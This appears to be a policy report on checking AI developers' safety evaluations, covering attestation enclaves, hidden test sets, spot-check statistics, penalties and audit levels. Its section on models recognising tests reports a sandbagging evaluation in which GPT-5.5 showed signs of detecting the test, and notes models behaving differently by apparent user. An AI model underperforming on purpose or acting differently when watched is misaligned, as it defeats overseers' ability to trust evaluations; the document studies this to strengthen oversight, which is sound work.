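The EU started requiring on-road emissions measurements for new types of diesel car in January 2016, at first only for monitoring. ICCT (2016) reports that the rules would let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road from September 2017, and 1.5 times from January 2020. *On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles* (Valverde Morales, Clairotte and colleagues, 2020) found that even with these generous margins, the rules forced carmakers to fit effective exhaust treatment.

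TU Dresden (2025) used roadside measurements from 2013 to 2023 and concluded that road tests brought diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions into line with the rules. Before that, emissions from new diesels had sometimes risen even as the limits tightened. The diesel emissions scandal also brought fines and bad publicity, so road tests may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### AI models that recognise tests

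AI models can recognise tests too. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by leading it to understand that a high score might cause its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. But its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples.

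The scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't underperform in this situation, but weaker evidence about how it would behave when it doesn't suspect a test, since a model might answer honestly because it thinks someone is checking. The 52% also doesn't show how often the model recognises ordinary tests, because this scenario included an unusually strong hint. Apollo could count only recognition that appeared in the written reasoning, so the true rate may have been higher.

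When Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, investigators could find emails, code and employees who had objected. If an AI model learns during training to recognise tests, there may be no such evidence, and the developer may not know it has happened. Fines and whistleblowers are much less useful in that case, because nobody at the company has done anything they would need to hide.

One way to detect test-gaming is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work. If a coding agent almost never takes forbidden shortcuts in tests but often does so in customers' projects, the tests are misleading. This method works for behaviour that happens often enough to measure, but not for a model's ability to help make a weapon, which should be assessed before a criminal tries to use it.

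For dangerous abilities, evaluators can instead check whether the model scores lower when its reasoning shows that it recognises the test. This requires access to the reasoning. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo that access in evaluations since GPT-5, but it does so voluntarily.

### Hardware attestation step by step

Hardware attestation lets an outsider check from a distance which model and which test a computer ran. The test takes place in an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. A typical process has six steps:

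1. **Measure the software.** As the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of each layer of software. It signs these hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
2. **Check the enclave.** The developer and the evaluator verify the signature using the manufacturer's certificate, and compare the hashes with those of software they trust. They also supply a new random number for the chip to include in its statement, so nobody can reuse an old one.
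3. **Load and measure the model and test.** The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the evaluator sends the questions and scoring code the same way. The enclave calculates a hash of each.
4. **Run the test.** Neither party can see the other's files.
5. **Sign the result.** The chip signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
6. **Verify the statement.** Anyone with the manufacturer's certificate can check the signature and compare the hashes with those on file.

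If someone changed the score from 31 to 13, the signature would no longer match. If the developer tested a weaker model, its hash would differ from the released model's. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the released model in an enclave too, so that each answer comes with proof that the audited model produced it.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens per second. At that speed, one attempt at a hacking task with a budget of 10 million tokens would take about two months. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without it, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, and using ordinary processors instead of a graphics chip multiplied it by about 22.

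Newer graphics chips have their own protected mode, which has greatly reduced the overhead of attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured the protected mode's overhead on a single chip. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a much larger model on a newer generation of chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

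| Study | Model size | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Ordinary processors | About 2.2 times the price |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | 7 and 30 billion | One H100 graphics chip | 11.5–20.2% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion | Four or eight B200 graphics chips | About 1.5–3% less output |

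Asad and Grunseid found losses of 30–40% when the software was badly configured. They work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, seems to have an interest in a low figure. They also assumed that the protection works and measured only the losses it causes. Producing the signed statement is quick, taking about 1.2 seconds in the system that *EnclaveX* (2026) describes.

### A trial with a commercial model

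*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test of a leading company's private model on another organisation's secret questions inside an enclave. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the safety questions, which no model had seen before, came from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, handled the encryption and judged the answers. The design was meant to keep the questions from Google and the model's parameters from AVERI.

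The trial shows that the method can work with a commercial model, but AVERI still had to trust Google a great deal. An enclave protects its users if the company that runs the computers and the company that makes the chips don't collude against them. In the trial, Google owned the model, ran the computers, and signed and verified the statement. Outsiders also couldn't inspect all of Google's code or independently rebuild part of the operating system. A stronger trial would use another company's computers and an outside verifier.

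Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, found that legal agreements and code review now slow such tests more than the computing does. Testing the largest models would also require many protected chips working together, which the team has not yet tried.

Attestation has limits even when the hardware works. A developer could run a test five times outside the enclave, learn which settings give a low score, and then attest only the sixth run. A valid signature also doesn't show whether the questions measure the right danger or whether the model recognised the test. An attacker who extracts the chip's secret key can forge attestations.

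### Is the released model the one that was tested?

A company may want to show auditors a cautious version of a model and give customers a more useful one. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) suggest giving every version a unique identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. Outsiders would still need a way to check that the identifier was correct.

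Ordinary updates cause the same problem without any dishonesty. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, checked whether OpenAI's identifiers could solve this. Over two months, they sent the same prompt 69,600 times across six model names and recorded the code that OpenAI returned to identify its configuration. OpenAI returned between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, even for dated versions that were supposed to stay fixed. A customer therefore can't use the code to confirm that they are getting the audited model. The variation doesn't prove that the models changed, because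 the code also depends on the software and hardware that run them.

A tester can use a statistical signature to detect changes to a model without the company's cooperation. The tester asks the model a fixed set of questions many times, records the pattern of its answers, and later checks whether the released model gives a similar pattern. Ristea and Mavroudis cite a tool that used eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. But telling different models apart is easier than noticing a small change to one of them. A company that recognised the questions could also make a new version answer them like the old one, so signatures are better at catching accidental changes than deliberate fraud.

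Zero-knowledge proofs could give much stronger evidence. The developer first publishes a hash of its model. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that the model with that hash produced the answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. Unlike attestation, this doesn't require trust in a chipmaker. But *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the overhead as "prohibitive", and Schnabl and colleagues say the method is orders of magnitude slower than theirs. Each proof also covers only the answer it comes with, so a company could still give customers a different model.

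For now, attestation is the more practical choice, but few customers can use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Google and Amazon sell protected computing but don't offer attested answers through their main services for using AI models. Regulators could start by requiring attestation for the test and for a sample of answers from the released model.

### Keeping the questions secret

Hidden questions are the best defence against a developer that tunes its model to a test. An outsider can write two sets of questions of equal difficulty, publish one and keep the other secret. If a model gets 90% on 200 public questions and 70% on 200 hidden ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The public questions have probably leaked into its training, intentionally or not. In a test for dangerous abilities, where a developer may want a low score, the warning sign would be a much lower score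 on the public questions than on the hidden ones.

Leaks seem to be common. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of them in roughly half of 31 models. They also cite a case in which a leading developer tried 27 private versions of its model on a public ranking and published the best result. Keeping the questions hidden wouldn't prevent this, so the outsider should also limit the number of attempts.

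When an evaluator sends a question to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can read it. Contracts can forbid the developer from saving the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that it complies. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private one.

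The simplest solution is to use each question once, as NIST's server does when testing cryptographic products. This is expensive for AI because experts have to write the questions. An evaluator with 1,000 questions that uses 200 for each model will run out after five models. Enclaves would let the evaluator reuse questions, which may be their most valuable benefit.

Keeping a test secret also has a drawback, because the developer can't point out wrong answers in the key to a test it has never seen. A second outside group should therefore review the questions. When the evaluator retires the questions, it can publish them so that everyone can check whether the test was fair.

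### Employees who can speak up

Volkswagen's engineers raised concerns in 2006 and again around 2013 with supervisors who then approved the software. Boeing's staff faced similar pressure. An AI company's test team should therefore report to someone who isn't responsible for launching the product, such as a committee of the board. Employees also need a legally protected way to report concerns to a regulator when that fails.

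Outsiders shouldn't have to wait for someone to come forward. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff as well as examine models and records. One possible model is Volkswagen's plea agreement, which required the company to accept an independent monitor for three years, with access to its documents and employees. The Department of Justice chose the monitor from candidates Volkswagen proposed, and the company couldn't employ the monitor for at least two years after the term ended.

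Direct contact with outside evaluators can also cause conflict. Suppose a company fires a safety researcher who told an evaluator about an unpublished test result. The company says the researcher broke its confidentiality rules, but the researcher replies that talking to the evaluator was part of the job.

If a company punished an employee for sharing confidential information with an evaluator, the public would struggle to tell who was right. Companies have good reasons to control information that could help hackers or competitors, and a well-meaning employee can break a reasonable rule. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for telling an evaluator something embarrassing. Whatever the real reason, the remaining staff might become more cautious.

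Before an evaluation begins, the developer and the evaluator should agree in writing on what staff may discuss, and publish as much of the agreement as they safely can. Someone outside the company's management should decide disputes about the agreement before anyone loses their job. Legal protection for reports to a regulator may not be enough, because evaluators learn much of what they need in ordinary technical conversations, before anyone thinks of it as whistleblowing.

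## How many spot checks are needed, and who should make them?

Secure logs and protected chips can't show that a developer chose a good test or tried hard enough, so outsiders also need to repeat some of the developer's work. Repeating all of it would cost about as much as outside testing. The number of spot checks needed depends on whether the inspector wants to catch a habit of misreporting or a single false result.

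### Patterns and single results

Suppose a developer reports thousands of test results, and a share f of them is false. A result picked at random is sound with probability 1 − f, so n results picked at random are all sound with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false result is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of results that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
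|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When there are many results, their total number hardly affects how many checks are needed, so 59 checks work about as well for 5,000 results as for 50,000. A small set needs slightly fewer. For example, if 10 of 200 results are false, 51 checks are enough.

The formula assumes that an inspector who repeats a false result always recognises it as false. If the inspector recognises it only half the time, catching a 5% share of false results takes 119 checks instead of 59.

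Random checks are much worse at finding one important lie than at finding widespread misreporting. Suppose 199 of a developer's 200 results are sound, but the company released a dangerous model because of the false one. Checking 20 results at random would have a 10% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require 190 checks. Outsiders should therefore repeat every test that a release decision depends on and a random sample of the rest.

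To do this, they need to know which tests decide a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear authority over decisions. A company with a vague framework could say afterwards that the false result hadn't mattered much.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors who repeat tests usually pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a good use of scarce time, but a developer that wanted to hide a model's dangerous ability would report an unsurprising score well below the threshold. To catch that, assessors also need to repeat some tests chosen at random.

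### How often regulators check other products

American radio rules require the private bodies that certify transmitters to test samples of the products they have approved. The FCC raised the rate from 2% to 5%, according to Interference Technology's *FCC Issues Requirements for TCB Post Market Surveillance*. The FCC's *TCB Surveillance* (2024) gives a lower rate of 1% for tests of how much radio energy a user's body absorbs. According to the FCC's *KDB 610077 Market Surveillance Overview* (2022), reading the label and the manual doesn't count towards the quota unless the certifier also tests the device.

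Certifiers approved 33,925 pieces of equipment in 2023, and 5% of that is about 1,700. A random sample of that size would almost certainly reveal a fault that affected 1% of products, but any particular faulty product would have only a one-in-20 chance of being picked. The 5% rate also works poorly for small certifiers. One with 85 approvals has to test five products, and if 5% of its products were faulty, it would have less than a one-in-four chance of finding any of them.

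ENERGY STAR, the American label for energy-efficient products, uses a higher rate. ENERGY STAR says certifiers test at least 10% of models a year in many categories. The EPA can nominate up to half of these models, and the certifier picks the rest at random. Certifiers completed tests of 1,218 models in 2023 (ENERGY STAR, 2024). A model that fails loses the label, according to ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products*. Both rates are below the 20% of readings that college staff repeated in Gujarat, and the ENERGY STAR minimum is also below the EPA's 15–20% for fuel economy.

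The organizations that make spot checks also need oversight. Tennakoon (2023), in *TCB Surveillance*, reports that 9 of the 41 radio certifiers failed to meet their testing requirements on time in 2022, and 1 of 39 failed in 2023. Tennakoon also describes companies that submitted a device without the required label and claimed that only that sample lacked it. When the FCC bought the same product itself, the label was missing there too. An AI inspector should likewise obtain the released model as a customer would, and not rely only on the copy that the developer supplies.

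Most radio products picked for a spot check go back to the laboratory that first tested them, which could easily repeat its own mistake. The FCC's *OET Seeks Comment on Revisions to Post-Market Surveillance Procedures* (2026) asks whether some should go to a different laboratory, whether inspectors should test products as sold instead of relying on the maker's test mode, and whether they should favour products closest to the legal limits. AI regulators will have to answer the same questions, and none of the main AI laws sets a sampling rate.

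### Is it misreporting or noise?

A developer and an inspector who both run an AI test honestly will rarely get the same score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 80%, and each of them uses a different set of 500 questions of the same kind. The standard error of each score (its typical distance from the true rate) is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference between the two independent scores is about 2.5 points, so the scores will be within about five points of each other 95% of the time.

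If the inspector reuses the developer's questions, the two scores should be closer, because neither party can get an easier set by luck. For example, if the model always solves 350 of the 500 questions, never solves 50, and has an even chance on each of the other 100, its average is still 80%, but only those 100 results can change between runs. About 95% of honest pairs of scores will then be within 2.8 points of each other. Honest scores differ by four points or more roughly one time in 200 when the questions are the same, compared with more than one time in ten when they are fresh, so a gap that large on the same questions would be quite suspicious.

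The inspector can estimate this noise by running the test several times and seeing which answers change. If both parties keep their marks for each question, the inspector can also check whether the changes go in both directions, as they would if they were due to chance.

An inspector who makes many checks will get false alarms. With a 95% limit, 20 checks of honest results have a 64% chance of producing at least one gap that looks too large. To lower that chance to 5%, the inspector would have to accept gaps of up to about 7.6 points in the example with fresh questions, and would then miss some real misreporting. A better response to a suspicious gap is to run more questions before accusing anyone.

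Gaps that are each within the limit can still be informative together. If the inspector gets a higher score than the developer in all ten independent comparisons, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result only about once in 1,000 times. The developer may have deflated its scores, or the inspector may have used better tools. Repeating the test first with the developer's exact settings and then with the inspector's own would help show which explanation is right.

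The model may also treat the two testers differently. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. Models were somewhat more cautious when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but they are another reason for inspectors to keep any description of the user identical in both runs.

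### When do checks deter cheating?

A company that cared only about money would report honestly if

d × F > G

If a company keeps what it gains from a false result even after being caught, the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure must exceed that gain to deter it. Suppose that releasing a model early is worth $50 million and that random checks have a 10% chance of exposing the false result behind the release. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million. If exposure also forced the company to withdraw the model and lose the whole gain, a penalty of just over $450 million would be enough.

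California's maximum of $1 million per violation wouldn't deter this company even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover reaches $500 million only if a company's annual sales are at least about $17 billion. Better detection is more practical than higher penalties. If inspectors repeated every test that decides a release and caught 90% of false results, a penalty of about $56 million would be enough to deter the company.

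Predictable checks are nearly useless as a deterrent. A regulator that repeats the same 20 of 200 tests every year checks 10% of results, but it has no chance of exposing a lie in the other 180, so no fine, however large, would deter one. Random checks are also better at deterring repeated lying. A company that falsified 10 of its 200 results would have about a two-in-three chance of being caught by 20 random checks.

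Fines are less effective against honest mistakes, because staff can't avoid an error they don't know they are making. But a company may look harder for errors if it is liable for careless ones. According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), a company can violate American radio rules by making a false statement in an application without a reasonable basis for it, even if the company didn't mean to deceive. A similar rule would suit AI, because a regulator could rarely prove that a team had deliberately stopped looking for a dangerous ability.

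### Four levels of assurance

Repeating a developer's tests can't reveal a model that the developer never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for company-wide audits, based on how much the auditor sees and how much it has to trust the company's claims.

| Level and duration | What auditors can see | What they can detect | What they can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
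|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, its written reasoning, selected documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in policy | Abilities that are hard to elicit; any intentional concealment | Possible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2: months | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
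| AAL-3: several years | Full access to all models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records, tests of hardware and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

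Spot checks of the developer's own tests begin at AAL-2, where auditors repeat a sample of internal evaluations and check that the released model is the one they examined. An AAL-1 auditor mostly has to trust the company's account of its internal processes. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million a year. These sums are large for an evaluator but small compared with the $50 million gain in the example above.

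The dates for the two highest levels depended on significant investment starting soon. *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage) describes plans for pilot audits, but as of early December 2026 there seems to be no published audit labelled AAL-2 or higher. METR's months of work inside Anthropic lasted as long as an AAL-2 audit and involved some of the same access, but the work focused on how fast AI research was advancing and didn't cover the whole company.

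### State institutes, auditors or rivals?

Government institutes are the best choice for drawing the random sample and for running tests that involve secret information. They can have legal powers to demand access to a model, and they don't need the developer's fees. But they may face political pressure. Staff at CAISI, the AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. A government could pressure such a centre to help a domestic company win a race or to punish a company it disliked. Publishing the sampling method in advance, but not the sample, would make this harder.

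Accredited private auditors could do most of the repeats, since there will be far more work than a government institute can staff. Brundage and colleagues want a body that inspects the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the auditors of public companies. They also want auditors to avoid relying on a single client. Other professions often consider it risky for one client to provide more than 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but an AI auditor may struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few leading developers.

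Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies also have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work before there is a standard to check against.

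Auditors also need to be free to report a failed check. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 early versions of the model as well as the final candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). But the testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release findings, and could publish without it only if they had independently tested the released model. An auditor should at least be able to tell a regulator about a failure immediately, whatever its contract says about publication.

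Rival developers could also check each other, as Elon Musk suggested. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. This brought in new methods, but it wasn't a spot check in the sense used here, because neither company repeated a random sample of the other's reported results. A rival gains from finding faults, so a neutral party should confirm any it reports. But two companies that test each other every year may both become lenient. Rivals are therefore useful for suggesting tests, but they shouldn't decide whether a model passes.

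### One possible schedule

| Check | When | What outsiders do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive tests | Before every major release | Repeat every test that decides the release, first with the developer's settings and then with their own | Accredited auditor; state institute for weapons risks |
| Random | At unannounced times during the year | Repeat at least 59 of the other results | State institute draws the sample; auditor runs it |
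| Risk-based | When a score is near a threshold, changes sharply or follows a change of plan | Repeat the test with more questions and a larger budget | Accredited auditor |
| Incident-triggered | Within days of a serious incident or a credible staff report | Examine the logs and repeat every test that should have predicted the problem | State institute, with power to demand records |
| Continuous | Every day after release | Use software to look for changes in the released model | Auditor |
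| Whole company | Once or twice a year | Review decisions, security and internal use of models | Auditor other than the one that repeats the tests |

Fifty-nine spot checks is a starting point, chosen to catch a developer that misreports 5% of its results. The developer should submit a complete list of its results before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, it could leave out results it doesn't want checked. A public random number, such as one from a lottery held after the list is submitted, could then be used to select the sample, so neither the developer nor the institute could influence the choice.

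Experts disagree about whether to sample a model's ordinary conversations as well. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to observe a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both have a point, since sampling is a good way to check common behaviour but not to find rare, dangerous abilities.

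A failed check should first lead to a larger repeat of the check and a joint review of the logs, with a short deadline. If the cause is an honest mistake, the developer should publish a correction and rerun every other result that used the same faulty software or settings. If the release decision depended on the result, the developer should hold back the model, or restrict it if it is already public, until the new result is in.

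If the developer can't explain the gap, outsiders should repeat all its tests for that risk, because one unexplained false result makes it more likely that there are others. Refusing to hand over records should also count as a failure, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would always refuse. If there is good evidence of deception, the regulator should impose a penalty larger than what the developer gained from it and revoke its right to rely on its own tests for that risk. The developer could earn that right back after, say, two years of outside assessments that match its own results.
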